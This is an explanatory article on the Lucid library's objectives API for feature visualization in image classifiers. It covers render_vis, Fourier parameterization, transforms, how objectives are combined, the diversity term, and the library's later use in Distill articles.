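# Lucid's objectives API for feature visualization

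## How Lucid optimizes an image, 2015 to 2018

Lucid is an open-source library that generates pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah, Ludwig Schubert and others wrote it at Google using TensorFlow, the company's machine-learning framework. The user chooses a part of the network, or a combination of parts, and expresses the choice as an *objective*, a function that takes the network's internal numbers and returns a single score. Lucid then starts from random noise and changes the image a little at a time to raise the score. This technique is called feature visualization. A related technique, attribution, starts from an existing picture and works out which regions of it caused a given response.

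Ready-made objectives sit in a module named `lucid.optvis.objectives`, and the function that does the optimizing is `render_vis`.

### Layers, channels and activations

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a sequence of layers. In a convolutional layer, many small filters slide across the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is called an *activation*. A filter whose weights match a diagonal edge has a high activation wherever the image has such an edge. The activations of one filter at all positions make up a *channel*, and the next layer takes all the channels as its input.

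*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes a layer's output as a three-dimensional cube. Two axes give the position in the image, the third gives the channel, and each cell holds an activation. Strictly, a *neuron* is one cell of that cube, meaning one channel at one position, but the word is also used for an entire channel. The library's tutorial, *Lucid*, has a heading about visualizing a neuron above code that visualizes an entire channel, and the Distill articles often use the word this way too.

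Most of Lucid's examples use one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, which had set a new state of the art for image classification and object detection in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Its layers have names like mixed3a, mixed4a and mixed5b, in order of depth. Early layers respond to things like edges and corners, and the last few respond to whole objects.

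Training changes a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization uses the same machinery with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Write *x* for the image and *f(x)* for the activation of interest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of *f* with respect to *x*. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number went up slightly. One step of gradient ascent is then

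*x* ← *x* + *η* ∇*f(x)*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A single step makes no visible difference. Several hundred of them can turn noise into fur, or wheels, or whatever the channel happens to respond to.

Searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a channel most is easier than optimizing an image. However, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that photographs mix the causes of an activation with things that merely tend to occur alongside them. A channel that fires on photographs of boats might respond to hulls, or just to water. Optimization adds a pattern only if the pattern raises the score or if nothing prevents it from appearing.

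### From DeepDream to a public library

The basic idea predates Lucid, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert credit it to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Google's work became public in June 2015 with *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted the image toward the class "banana". This did not work very well until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural photographs, such as correlations between neighboring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" unexpectedly included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

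The same blog post described a looser method, which became famous as DeepDream, in which the user chooses a layer but no particular channel. According to TensorFlow's documentation, DeepDream runs an image forward through the network, computes a gradient from the chosen layer's activations, and changes the image to increase them. This strengthens patterns that are already faintly present. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird looks more like one after each pass, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Google released the code, and a small art movement grew up around it.

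DeepDream shows what excites a layer as a whole, which tells a researcher little about any one channel. *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill on November 7, 2017, visualized individual channels, and its appendix shows every channel of GoogLeNet. The article ends with a detailed account of who did what. Mordvintsev had found in earlier work that normalizing the frequencies in the gradient had a radical effect on the images. Olah reinterpreted this as adaptive gradient descent in a different coordinate system, and the two tried a number of ways to encode an image. Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term, which penalizes similarity between images optimized in the same run, and Olah refined it. Schubert made several of the diagrams and the GoogLeNet appendix. Mordvintsev wrote the code behind the experiments, all three refined it into Lucid, and the article credits Mordvintsev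 and Olah with particularly important abstractions.

The public repository dates from January 25, 2018, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the library on March 6 in a Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which has the same title as a Distill article published that day. They released it with notebooks, documents that mix text with code and run in a web browser without setup. The tutorial is one of these notebooks, and the published copy still contains the scores from its authors' runs.

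### One call of render_vis

The tutorial's first example is a single line: `render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`. The string is shorthand for channel 476 of layer mixed4a. The suffix `pre_relu` means that Lucid reads the activations before the network replaces negative values with zero. This helps because a unit stuck at zero has no gradient, and so gives the optimizer nothing to go on. Each step then runs in this order:

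1. Lucid builds the image from its *parameters*, the numbers that the optimizer is free to change. They start out random. By default they encode one image of 128 by 128 pixels as Fourier coefficients, which a fixed calculation converts into pixel colors.
2. It transforms the image at random, with small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Every step draws new ones.
3. It runs the transformed image through the network and collects the activations.
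4. It evaluates the objective on those activations, which gives one number, the score.
5. It computes the gradient of the score, back through the network, the transformations and the conversion to pixels, all the way to the parameters. An optimizer named Adam then updates them. Adam is a refinement of plain gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each parameter to the gradients that the parameter has had so far.

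The loop repeats until it reaches the last step count in the `thresholds` argument. Lucid saves the image at each count, so thresholds of 32, 128 and 512 produce three snapshots of a single run. The default is one image after 512 steps. Lucent, a volunteer-made version of Lucid for PyTorch, kept this interface and default.

In symbols, let *θ* stand for the parameters, *g* for the function that turns them into an image, *t* for a random transformation and *f* for the objective. Lucid looks for the *θ* that makes

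*f*(*t*(*g*(*θ*)))

large on average over the random choices of *t*. Each of the three functions is an argument of `render_vis`, and a user can replace any of them without touching the other two. The objective *f* defines what to visualize. The parameterization *g* defines how numbers describe an image, and the transforms *t* define which disturbances the pattern has to survive. Objectives can also be added together and scaled like ordinary numbers, a feature with enough consequences to need its own treatment. The other two parts exist largely because of noise.

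### Why plain pixels give noise

The most obvious parameterization is the pixels themselves. Without further constraints, gradient ascent on pixels raises the activation, often a lot, but the resulting image is mostly a meaningless high-frequency texture that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Carefully tuning the learning rate does not remove this texture. If the run goes on long enough, some of what the channel detects tends to appear underneath it.

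Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand where these patterns come from. They see them as closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully computed changes that make a classifier go wrong. They also identify one cause in the network's architecture. Many convolutional layers have a stride, meaning that the filter skips positions as it moves. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two placements and the pixels in between fall under only one, so the gradient reaches some pixels by more routes than others. Pooling layers, which condense small blocks of activations into one number each, have a similar effect. Each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image at every step.

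A direct way to reduce high-frequency noise is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step. Real edges are also high-frequency features, so this suppresses them along with the noise. The most restrictive approach is to train a second network to generate realistic pictures and search only among its outputs. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

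Random transformation is a milder constraint than a generator. A texture one pixel wide activates the channel only when it lines up with the filters' strides, and shifting the image by a pixel or rotating it a few degrees breaks that alignment. Such a texture scores badly under most random transformations, so later steps gradually remove it. An eye or a patch of fur twenty pixels across hardly changes under the same shifts and rotations. Even small transformations are very effective on images.

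For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* used the following sequence at every step:

- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges;
- shift it by up to 16 pixels;
- scale it by a factor from the list 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05;
- rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
- shift it again, by up to 8 pixels;
- crop the padding off.

The article's runs lasted 2,560 steps, five times Lucid's default, and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. The longer runs account for much of the saturation in the article's images, so Lucid's default settings should produce paler ones. Setting `thresholds=[2560]` restores the saturation.

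Frequency penalties and random transformations worked on the networks of 2017, but according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), they fail on large modern classifiers.

### Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors

The remaining remedy, which the article describes as its biggest technical contribution, changes the parameters that the optimizer adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, some slow (a gradual change from a dark side to a light side) and some fast (stripes one pixel wide). The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains. These amounts, called Fourier coefficients, describe the image as completely as its pixels do. Lucid lets the optimizer change the coefficients, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones,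 so the rescaling gives slow waves a large multiplier and fast waves a small one.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Say that wave *k* has amplitude *a* = *s·z*, where *z* is the parameter that the optimizer controls and *s* is the fixed multiplier. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to *z* is *s* times the gradient with respect to *a*. A plain gradient step changes *z* by *η* times that amount, and this in turn changes the amplitude *a* by

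*η s*² ∂*f*/∂*a*.

If one wave has ten times the frequency of another and a tenth of its multiplier, the same gradient changes it only a hundredth as much. Lucid uses Adam, which partly evens out the steps between parameters, so the ratio is closer to a tenth. Fine texture still develops if the gradient consistently favors it over many steps, which is how real edges survive. A penalty would counteract fine texture on every step, however consistent the gradient.

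Lucid uses waves because neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and changing one pixel alone breaks that pattern. If the correlation between a pixel and its neighbor is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, so the optimizer can change one without breaking the pattern. Colors need separate handling because red, green and blue also rise and fall together. "Feature Visualization" measures this correlation across the training images and uses the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, to define three new color coordinates without it.

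A change of coordinates like this is called preconditioning in optimization. In theory it doesn't move the peaks of the objective, but it changes the route a run takes and therefore which peak it reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not settle whether preconditioning only speeds up the climb or also steers it toward more natural images. Plain gradient descent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is just slow. But with everything else switched off, preconditioning does seem to reduce the high-frequency patterns. They found that it produced much better images more quickly, and that adding random transformations improved the images further. They also acknowledged that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings to tune.

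### What the tutorial's scores measure

The *Lucid* tutorial varies the transforms and then the parameterization, and prints the score of each run after 512 steps. The runs below all target channels of mixed4a.

| Channel | Parameterization | Transforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | default | none | 2420.1 |
| 476 | default | shift of up to 2 pixels | 1853.5 |
| 476 | default | full set | 1196.0 |
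| 476 | default | default | 1150.8 |
| 2 | plain pixels | default | 808.8 |
| 2 | Fourier, decorrelated colors | default | 1191.0 |

The full set has wider ranges of scaling and rotation than the article's, with scale factors from 0.80 to 1.19 and angles from −10 to 9 degrees. But its list of angles repeats the small ones, so about two thirds of the randomly drawn angles fall between −2 and 1 degrees.

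For channel 476, a shift of two pixels lowers the score by 23 percent, and the full set of transforms lowers it by about half. Switching the transforms off would still be a mistake, because a higher score does not necessarily mean a more informative image. Much of the extra activation in the first row presumably comes from patterns that work only in one exact alignment, and those patterns are the least useful for understanding how the channel behaves on photographs.

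The drop from 2420.1 to 1196.0 also combines the transforms' effect on the optimization with their effect on the measurement, because Lucid computes the score from the transformed image. The 1196.0 is for a copy that Lucid had just randomly scaled and rotated, and the 2420.1 is for an untransformed image. Running all the finished images through the network again without transforms would be a cleaner test, but the tutorial does not do this.

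For channel 2, in contrast, the method that should give the cleaner picture also scores 47 percent higher. The two results are compatible. Transforms make the task harder because a pattern has to work under many disturbances at once, so they lower the score that any image can reach. The change of coordinates speeds up optimization without changing the task, so the run in plain pixels may just have made less progress by step 512. The tutorial turns on the Fourier encoding and the color decorrelation together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

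Each score comes from a single run with a random start and random transforms. Lucid's notebooks contain two more runs of channel 476 with essentially the default settings, which ended at 1281.2 and 1235.3, against 1150.8 in the table. Since these near-identical runs differ by up to 130 points, the 45-point gap between the full set and the default transforms is probably due to chance. The gap of more than 1,200 points between no transforms and the full set is much too large to be chance. Channel 2 has no repeat runs, but if its scores vary about as much, its 382-point gap would also be well outside the spread.

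## How objectives are defined and combined in the 2018 release

An objective in Lucid is a Python object that wraps a function. The function takes one argument, named `T` by convention, and returns one number, the score. `T` looks up activations. For example, `T("mixed4a")` returns the activations of layer mixed4a for the image being optimized.

This indirection suits the TensorFlow of 2018, in which a program first built a graph (a complete description of the calculation) and then ran it. A user writes the objective before calling `render_vis`, when there is no graph yet and so no activations to refer to. Wrapping the calculation in a function lets `render_vis` build the graph and make `T` before calling the objective.

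### Arithmetic on objectives

A code comment in the Lucid tutorial describes objectives as "a class that implements addition". A stripped-down version of the class fits in a few lines:

```python
class Objective:
    def __init__(self, func):
        self.func = func
    def __call__(self, T):
        return self.func(T)
    def __add__(self, other):
        return Objective(lambda T: self(T) + other(T))
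```

Adding two objectives with a plus sign calls Python's `__add__` method, which returns a third objective that evaluates both on the same `T` and sums their values. Multiplying an objective by a number also returns a new objective, with the score scaled by that number. Subtracting an objective is the same as adding it with a weight of −1.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

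∇(*αf* + *βg*) = *α*∇*f* + *β*∇*g*

The weights set how strongly each term influences the image, and a negative weight makes the optimizer minimize a term instead of maximizing it. The ratio between the weights matters much more than their overall scale, because multiplying the whole objective by ten does not change which image scores highest, and Adam largely cancels the change in step size.

Lucid's style-transfer notebook uses subtraction, negation and multiplication by a number. The *Custom Objectives* page in the documentation for Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, also lists division. Lucid's notebooks don't use division, since multiplying by 0.5 gives the same result as dividing by 2.

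Python's built-in `sum` also works on a list of objectives and gives the same score as `Objective.sum`. However, it adds the objectives one at a time, and each addition wraps the previous description in a new one, so a long list ends up with an unreadable label of the form Sum(a + Sum(b + Sum(…))). `Objective.sum` takes the whole list at once and produces one flat label. The labels matter when a user has `render_vis` print the terms separately, which is the easiest way to see whether one term dominates the others.

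According to Lucent's documentation, the string shorthand "layer:n" becomes `channel(layer, n)`, while ready-made objectives and plain functions pass through unchanged.

### What the built-in targets measure

Write *A*[*x*, *y*, *c*] for the activation of channel *c* at position (*x*, *y*), and *H* and *W* for the height and width of the layer's grid. The main targets are then:

| Target | Formula | What it asks for |
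|---|---|---|
| Neuron | *A*[*x*, *y*, *c*] | the pattern at one position |
| Channel | (1/*HW*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *A*[*x*, *y*, *c*] | the pattern anywhere and everywhere |
| Direction | (1/*HW*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> *v*<sub>c</sub> *A*[*x*, *y*, *c*] | a pattern that suits a weighted mix of channels |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ<sub>x,y,c</sub> *A*[*x*, *y*, *c*]² | anything that excites the layer |
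| Class | the class's logit | evidence for one label |

The channel target is an average over positions, as Lucent's *Native Objectives* states, so repeating the pattern across the image can raise the score. The neuron target uses a single position, so it rewards only one copy of the pattern. If the user doesn't specify a position, the neuron target uses the center of the grid, or the bottom right of the four central cells when the grid's height and width are even.

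A logit is the raw number that a classifier computes for a label before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing logits gives better-looking images than maximizing probabilities, even though probabilities seem the more natural choice. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to make "dog" probable is often to remove the evidence for everything else. *Feature Visualization* also considers that softmax may simply be hard to optimize through, but a standard remedy for that gave no improvement over using the probabilities directly.

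The direction is the most general of these targets. If the vector *v* has 1 in positions 476 and 465 and 0 everywhere else, the inner sum reduces to *A*[*x*, *y*, 476] + *A*[*x*, *y*, 465], and averaging that over positions gives the sum of the two channel objectives. Adding two channels from one layer is therefore the same as choosing a direction with two non-zero entries. An implementation that also divided by the number of channels would give a smaller score, but the same image would maximize it. This equivalence depends on the dot product. It would fail for cosine similarity, which ignores how strongly the layer responds and considers only the proportions between channels.

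Lucid's notebook on combining neurons includes a run for a random direction in mixed4d, defined by 528 random weights, that scored 61.1. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so Lucid's direction objective is evidently not a pure cosine. Random directions help check whether single channels are special. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single channels do, and said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions.

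Addition also works across layers, where no single direction could do the same. The more interesting question is what an image looks like when it has to serve two channels. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. (Both neurons are whole channels here.)

### Two channels in one image, or in two

Sharing an image costs something, and the scores in the notebooks give an idea of how much. A user can avoid the cost by optimizing a batch, several images in one run, and tying each objective to one image by its index:

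```python
channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476, batch=0) + channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 460, batch=1)
```

The table compares the score of each combined run with the total of the two channels' separate runs in the same notebook.

| Channels | Images | Separate total | Combined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4a 476 and 465 | one | 2936.1 | 2312.0 | 79% |
| mixed4a 476 and mixed4b 111 | one | 1938.1 | 1272.9 | 66% |
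| mixed4a 476 and 460 | two | 2953.7 | 2810.6 | 95% |

With two images, the channels share no pixels. The gradient for the first image contains only the first objective, so in principle the pair should do as well as two separate runs. The 5 percent shortfall is 143 points, which is about how much repeated runs of channel 476 alone differ, so chance would account for it.

In the first row, both channels share every pixel, and a patch that is ideal for one leaves less room for the other. Channel 476 scored 1150.8 alone and channel 465 scored 1785.3. If those scores are close to the most each channel can reach, the shared image excites both, because channel 476 must contribute at least 2312.0 − 1785.3 = 526.7 and channel 465 at least 1161.2.

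The second row is less convincing because its combined score is only 126 points above the 1146.8 that channel 476 reached alone, which is within the usual spread. A sum can be high even when one term is low, so the optimizer may have mostly increased the stronger channel's score.

These are all single random runs, and the one-image and two-image rows use different pairs of channels, so the table only illustrates the effect. A run from the interpolation example below allows a somewhat fairer comparison.

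### Interpolating between channels

Lucid's interpolation notebook extends the batch to five images and changes the weights gradually from one channel to the other:

| Image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on channel 476 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight on channel 460 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Written out, this is ten channel objectives inside one `Objective.sum`. The built-in `channel_interpolate` builds the same thing for a batch of any size. For image *k* of *N*, counting from zero, it uses

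(1 − *w*) *C*₁ + *w* *C*₂, with *w* = *k*/(*N* − 1),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two channel scores for that image, and it adds up the results. The middle image has half of each channel, so it has the same best image as the plain sum.

The five-image run ended at 5700.6. Each channel has a total weight of 2.5, so if every image activated both channels as strongly as a solo run does, the total would be 2.5 × 2953.7, or about 7384. The run's score is 77 percent of that.

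The evidence that the middle images blend the two patterns comes from the pictures, not the score. If the two end images scored as well as in the two-image run, the three middle images scored about 2890 in total. Three images that each activated only their more heavily weighted channel could reach about 3050. In the second picture, however, round ovals start to appear in the pattern of channel 476. Judging pictures by eye is rather subjective. Malov (2025), in *Neuron Activations to CLIP Embeddings*, optimized images for combinations of two neurons, then ran them through CLIP, a separate network that turns an image into a vector, to look for geometric structure.

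The series is also hard to read as a gradual change because each image starts from its own noise, so an eye may sit in the top left of one frame and the bottom right of the next. The five images that the notebook optimizes for channel 460 alone also differ from one another. Some of the variation along an interpolation therefore comes from the different random starts.

Lucid has two remedies. The `alignment` objective compares the activations of images in the batch at a chosen layer and penalizes their differences:

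−Σ<sub>a&lt;b</sub> *d*(*a*, *b*) / *r*<sup>b−a</sup>

Here *d* is a measure built from squared differences between the activations of images *a* and *b*, and *r* is the decay ratio. The notebook sets *r* to 5, so each additional step between two images in the batch divides the penalty by five. It applies the term at mixed3b and mixed4a with a weight of 0.1. Because neighboring images influence each other, each one no longer reflects only its own weights, and the notebook recommends treating the result as a mostly aesthetic experiment.

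The other remedy is to share part of the parameterization. Each image is the sum of its own Fourier image and several coarser grids, some common to the whole batch and some that change smoothly from the first image to the last. The common part keeps the layout the same across images while letting the details vary. In the notebook's example, a yellow swirl in one corner gradually turns into an eye without moving. According to Lucent's documentation, sharing works quite well by itself and `alignment` may be obsolete.

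As an intermediate step, the notebook includes an extreme case in which six frames share every pixel, so the "series" is one image repeated six times. Each channel's weights then add up to 3, so the run's score of 6464.3 means that channels 476 and 460 together reached about 2155 in that image. This is 73 percent of their separate total, compared with 95 percent when the same two channels had an image each. The comparison is imperfect because the shared image used plain pixels instead of Fourier coefficients, which may also have lowered its score.

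### Penalties on the image itself

Some objectives depend only on the image's pixels, not on the network's layers. Before feature visualization used Fourier coefficients to represent images, penalties of this kind were a main way to reduce noise. Lucid's notebook on noise combines three of them with an objective for channel 452 of mixed4b, using a 64-pixel-wide image represented directly as pixels and no random transforms.

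`L1` adds up the distance of every color value from a constant:

Σ |*x*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5|

On a scale from 0 to 1, the constant 0.5 is mid-gray, so the penalty discourages strong colors that don't increase the channel's activation. `total_variation` adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it is low for smooth areas and high for speckled ones.

`blur_input_each_step` imitates the older method of blurring the image at every step. Let *B*(*x*) be the blurred image. A function that does the job is

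½ Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *B*(*x*)<sub>i</sub>)²

with the blurred copy held constant while computing the gradient. The gradient is then simply *x* − *B*(*x*). With a weight of −*k* and a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient ascent gives

*x* ← *x* − *k*(*x* − *B*(*x*)) = (1 − *k*)*x* + *k* *B*(*x*),

which moves the image a fraction *k* of the way toward its blurred copy. This is the rule in Lucent's documentation. It holds exactly only for plain gradient steps. The notebook uses *k* = 1, which would replace the image with its blurred copy at every step if the rule applied literally. Adam takes much smaller steps.

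### Custom objectives and Gram matrices

When no built-in objective fits, the `wrap_objective` decorator turns an ordinary function into an `Objective`, with all the arithmetic included. A decorator is a line above a Python function that modifies it. For instance, this defines a target that rewards only the strongest position in a channel:

```python
@wrap_objective
def peak(layer, c):
    return lambda T: tf.reduce_max(T(layer)[..., c])
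```

The outer function receives the user's settings straight away. The inner one waits for `T`.

A larger example in Lucid's style-transfer notebook redraws a photograph of Big Ben in the style of *The Starry Night*. It puts the image being optimized, the photograph and the painting in one batch. A custom objective measures how far the optimized image's activations are from the photograph's for content and the painting's for style. It compares activations directly at mixed3b for content, and compares their Gram matrices at five layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4c, for style.

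A Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels:

*G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *A*[*x*, *y*, *i*] · *A*[*x*, *y*, *j*]

The matrix entry for channels *i* and *j* is large if the two channels tend to be active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, which is a fair working definition of style. The goal is to minimize both differences, so the objective is −100 × (content difference) − (style difference).

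### The diversity term, its sign and its weight

The diversity term reuses this idea in reverse. A channel may respond to several different things, but one optimized image usually shows only one of them. To bring out the others, the user optimizes a batch and penalizes images for having similar styles. With *G*<sub>a</sub> for the Gram matrix of image *a*, written out as one long vector, the similarity is

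*S* = Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> (*G*<sub>a</sub> · *G*<sub>b</sub>) / (‖*G*<sub>a</sub>‖ ‖*G*<sub>b</sub>‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, and equals 1 when the styles match exactly.

Lucid's diversity notebook applies it to four images and channel 9 of mixed5a:

```python
param_f = lambda: param.image(128, batch=4)
obj = channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9) - 100 * diversity("mixed5a")
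```

The channel objective has no batch index here, so it averages over all four images. The run's final value of 745.2 includes the penalty, so it isn't the channel's activation.

The signs of `diversity` and `alignment` are easy to get wrong because Lucid's code uses opposite conventions for them. *Feature Visualization* defines its diversity term as −*S* and adds it, but Lucid's `diversity` returns the similarity itself, so the user has to subtract it. `alignment` already includes the minus sign, so the user adds it. Lucid gives no error message if the sign is wrong, but adding `diversity` would make the four images more alike, and subtracting `alignment` would drive neighbors apart.

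| Term | Its value rises when | Sign in the notebooks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `diversity` | images have similar styles | minus | 100 |
| `alignment` | nearby images match | plus | 0.1 |
| `L1` | colors move away from gray | minus | 0.05 |
| `total_variation` | neighboring pixels differ | minus | 0.25 |
| `blur_input_each_step` | the image has fine detail | minus | 1 |

The weights differ so much because the unweighted terms differ greatly in size. With four images, *S* is at most 12, while channel scores run to hundreds or thousands, so a weight of 1 would give *S* little effect on the optimization. The `L1` penalty adds up 12,288 color values for a 64×64-pixel image and can reach 6,144, so a weight of 0.05 limits it to about 300.

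The size of a term is only a rough guide to its influence, because the optimizer responds to gradients and a large term that hardly changes has little effect. Good weights also don't carry over from one setting to another. Doubling the image's width and height spreads the channel's average over about four times as many positions, so each pixel affects the channel score roughly a quarter as much, while its effect on the `L1` penalty stays the same. An `L1` weight that worked at 64 pixels is therefore about four times as strong relative to the channel score at 128.

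When the balance is right, the diversity term can correct a wrong first impression of what a channel responds to. A single optimized image for channel 143 of mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the channel responds mainly to fur texture, and photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. With the term, images for channel 9 of mixed5a show several kinds of ball. Those for channel 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that a single channel isn't always a sensible unit to study.

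*Feature Visualization* lists two drawbacks of the diversity term. First, it can add things unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes. An eye changes the Gram matrix, so it can lower the penalty without increasing the activation. Second, the images can differ in unnatural ways. For the ball channel, the ideal result would be a soccer ball in one image and a golf or tennis ball in another, but the formula doesn't favor this over images that mix their features. Methods that start by grouping real photographs can separate such cases more naturally, though they may be less helpful for predicting how the network will behave on different data. The term can take other forms, such as a penalty on the cosine similarity of different images, but the paper says that little was yet understood about the benefits of each.

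## Use in Distill articles and ports to PyTorch, 2018 to 2026

Most of the Distill articles that followed *Feature Visualization* used simple objectives, either a channel or a direction, but optimized hundreds or thousands of images with them.

### What the articles optimized

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses the channel objective to build a "semantic dictionary". A photograph produces several hundred activations at each position of a layer, one per channel. The dictionary pairs each activation with the optimized image for its channel and sorts the pairs by activation size, so a reader sees pictures of ears and fur instead of channel numbers. Describing the channels in words would lose detail, because GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

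The same article's activation grids use the direction objective. For each position in a layer, the weights of the direction are the activations that the photograph produced there. Layer mixed4d has 14 by 14 positions for an input of the usual size, so its grid takes 196 images, which fit in one expression:

```python
Objective.sum([direction("mixed4d", v, batch=n)
               for n, v in enumerate(vectors)])
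```

Each image shows the mix of features that the network detected in one part of the photograph. Since 196 images are a lot to look at, the article also reduces them to a few groups with non-negative matrix factorization. The activations form a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, which this method approximates as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One contains a direction for each group, which Lucid can visualize, and the other contains the group's strength at each position. The groups describe a single photograph and must be recomputed for each new one.

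*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extends the grid from one photograph to a million. It places similar activation vectors near each other on a flat map, averages the vectors in each cell of the map, and optimizes an image for each average. The resulting overview of a whole layer shows some of the classifier's flawed associations, such as noodles counting as evidence for "wok" over "frying pan".

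*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, 2018) keeps the familiar objectives but changes what the optimizer adjusts. In one example, the optimizer adjusts the texture of a 3D model, which a renderer draws from random viewpoints as input to the network. Any parameterization works as long as gradients can pass from the pixels back to the parameters.

The Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles that began in 2020, returned to single channels to work out how the weights of InceptionV1 build each feature from earlier ones. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares a feature visualization to a variable name in a program, because it replaces an arbitrary number with a more meaningful symbol. To explain how a channel is built, the article shows the channels in the previous layer with the strongest weights to it, along with those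 weights. Feature visualizations make these diagrams readable, but a misleading image would mislabel its channel.

The last and most elaborate objective appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues, 2021), which studied CLIP. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Maximizing only the activation of such a neuron tends to mix these subjects in one image, and the diversity term separates them only by chance. Goh and colleagues therefore steered each image toward a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They first trained a simple classifier to recognize the theme from the activations of an earlier layer. To the neuron's activation, the objective adds a term that rewards activity in the earlier layer that both fits the theme and helps to activate the neuron. The term measures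 this help by attribution (activation times gradient), the other main technique in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

### A foreground against its background

One of Lucid's notebooks, on semi-transparent images, takes the arithmetic further than any of these articles. It gives every pixel a fourth number, the opacity *α*, between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

*αF* + (1 − *α*)*B*,

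where *F* is the foreground and *B* the background. If the foreground is opaque only where the channel needs it, *α* becomes a cut-out of the pattern that the channel responds to. The notebook tests whether the cut-out improves when the background actively works against it.

That requires the optimizer to raise the channel's activation through the foreground and lower it through the background, in the same run. The notebook does this by putting two copies of the mixture in one batch. In copy 0, the background counts as a constant, so the gradient reaches only *F* and *α*. In copy 1, *F* and *α* count as constants, and the gradient reaches only *B*. With *C*₀ and *C*₁ for the channel's activation in the two copies, the objective is

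*C*₀ − *C*₁ − 10,000 (mean *α* − 0.25)².

The two copies have identical pixels, so *C*₀ and *C*₁ are always equal and cancel out of the score. This run's score therefore measures only the opacity penalty, not how well the channel is doing. The gradients of *C*₀ and *C*₁ do not cancel, because they go to different parameters.

The penalty is meant to stop the foreground from scoring well just by covering everything. It is 5,625 points for a fully opaque image but only 100 for a mean opacity of 0.35.

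Changing one minus sign to a plus makes the background support the foreground instead of opposing it. The notebook compares three opposing backgrounds, three supporting ones and pure noise, on three channels. Its developers had weakly expected opposing backgrounds to give the tightest cut-outs, but these did no better than random noise on average, which they called a null result. An opposing background may even make the cut-out worse, since the foreground can block it by turning opaque around the object as well. The developers compared the images by eye, and ears and other landmarks appeared in different places from one image to the next. In a second experiment, they tried to align these landmarks with shared parameters, but the sharing was apparently too strong and made the images practically identical.

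Arithmetic on objectives can express only part of this design. The notebook blocks gradients while building the image, and it has to replace `render_vis` with its own optimization loop.

### OpenAI Microscope and the end of maintenance

In 2020 OpenAI, where several of Lucid's developers then worked, published Microscope, a catalogue of images made with Lucid for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Looking up a neuron in it takes seconds instead of minutes. Optimizing images for every channel of a network can take hundreds of GPU hours, and a shared catalogue saves research groups from each repeating that work.

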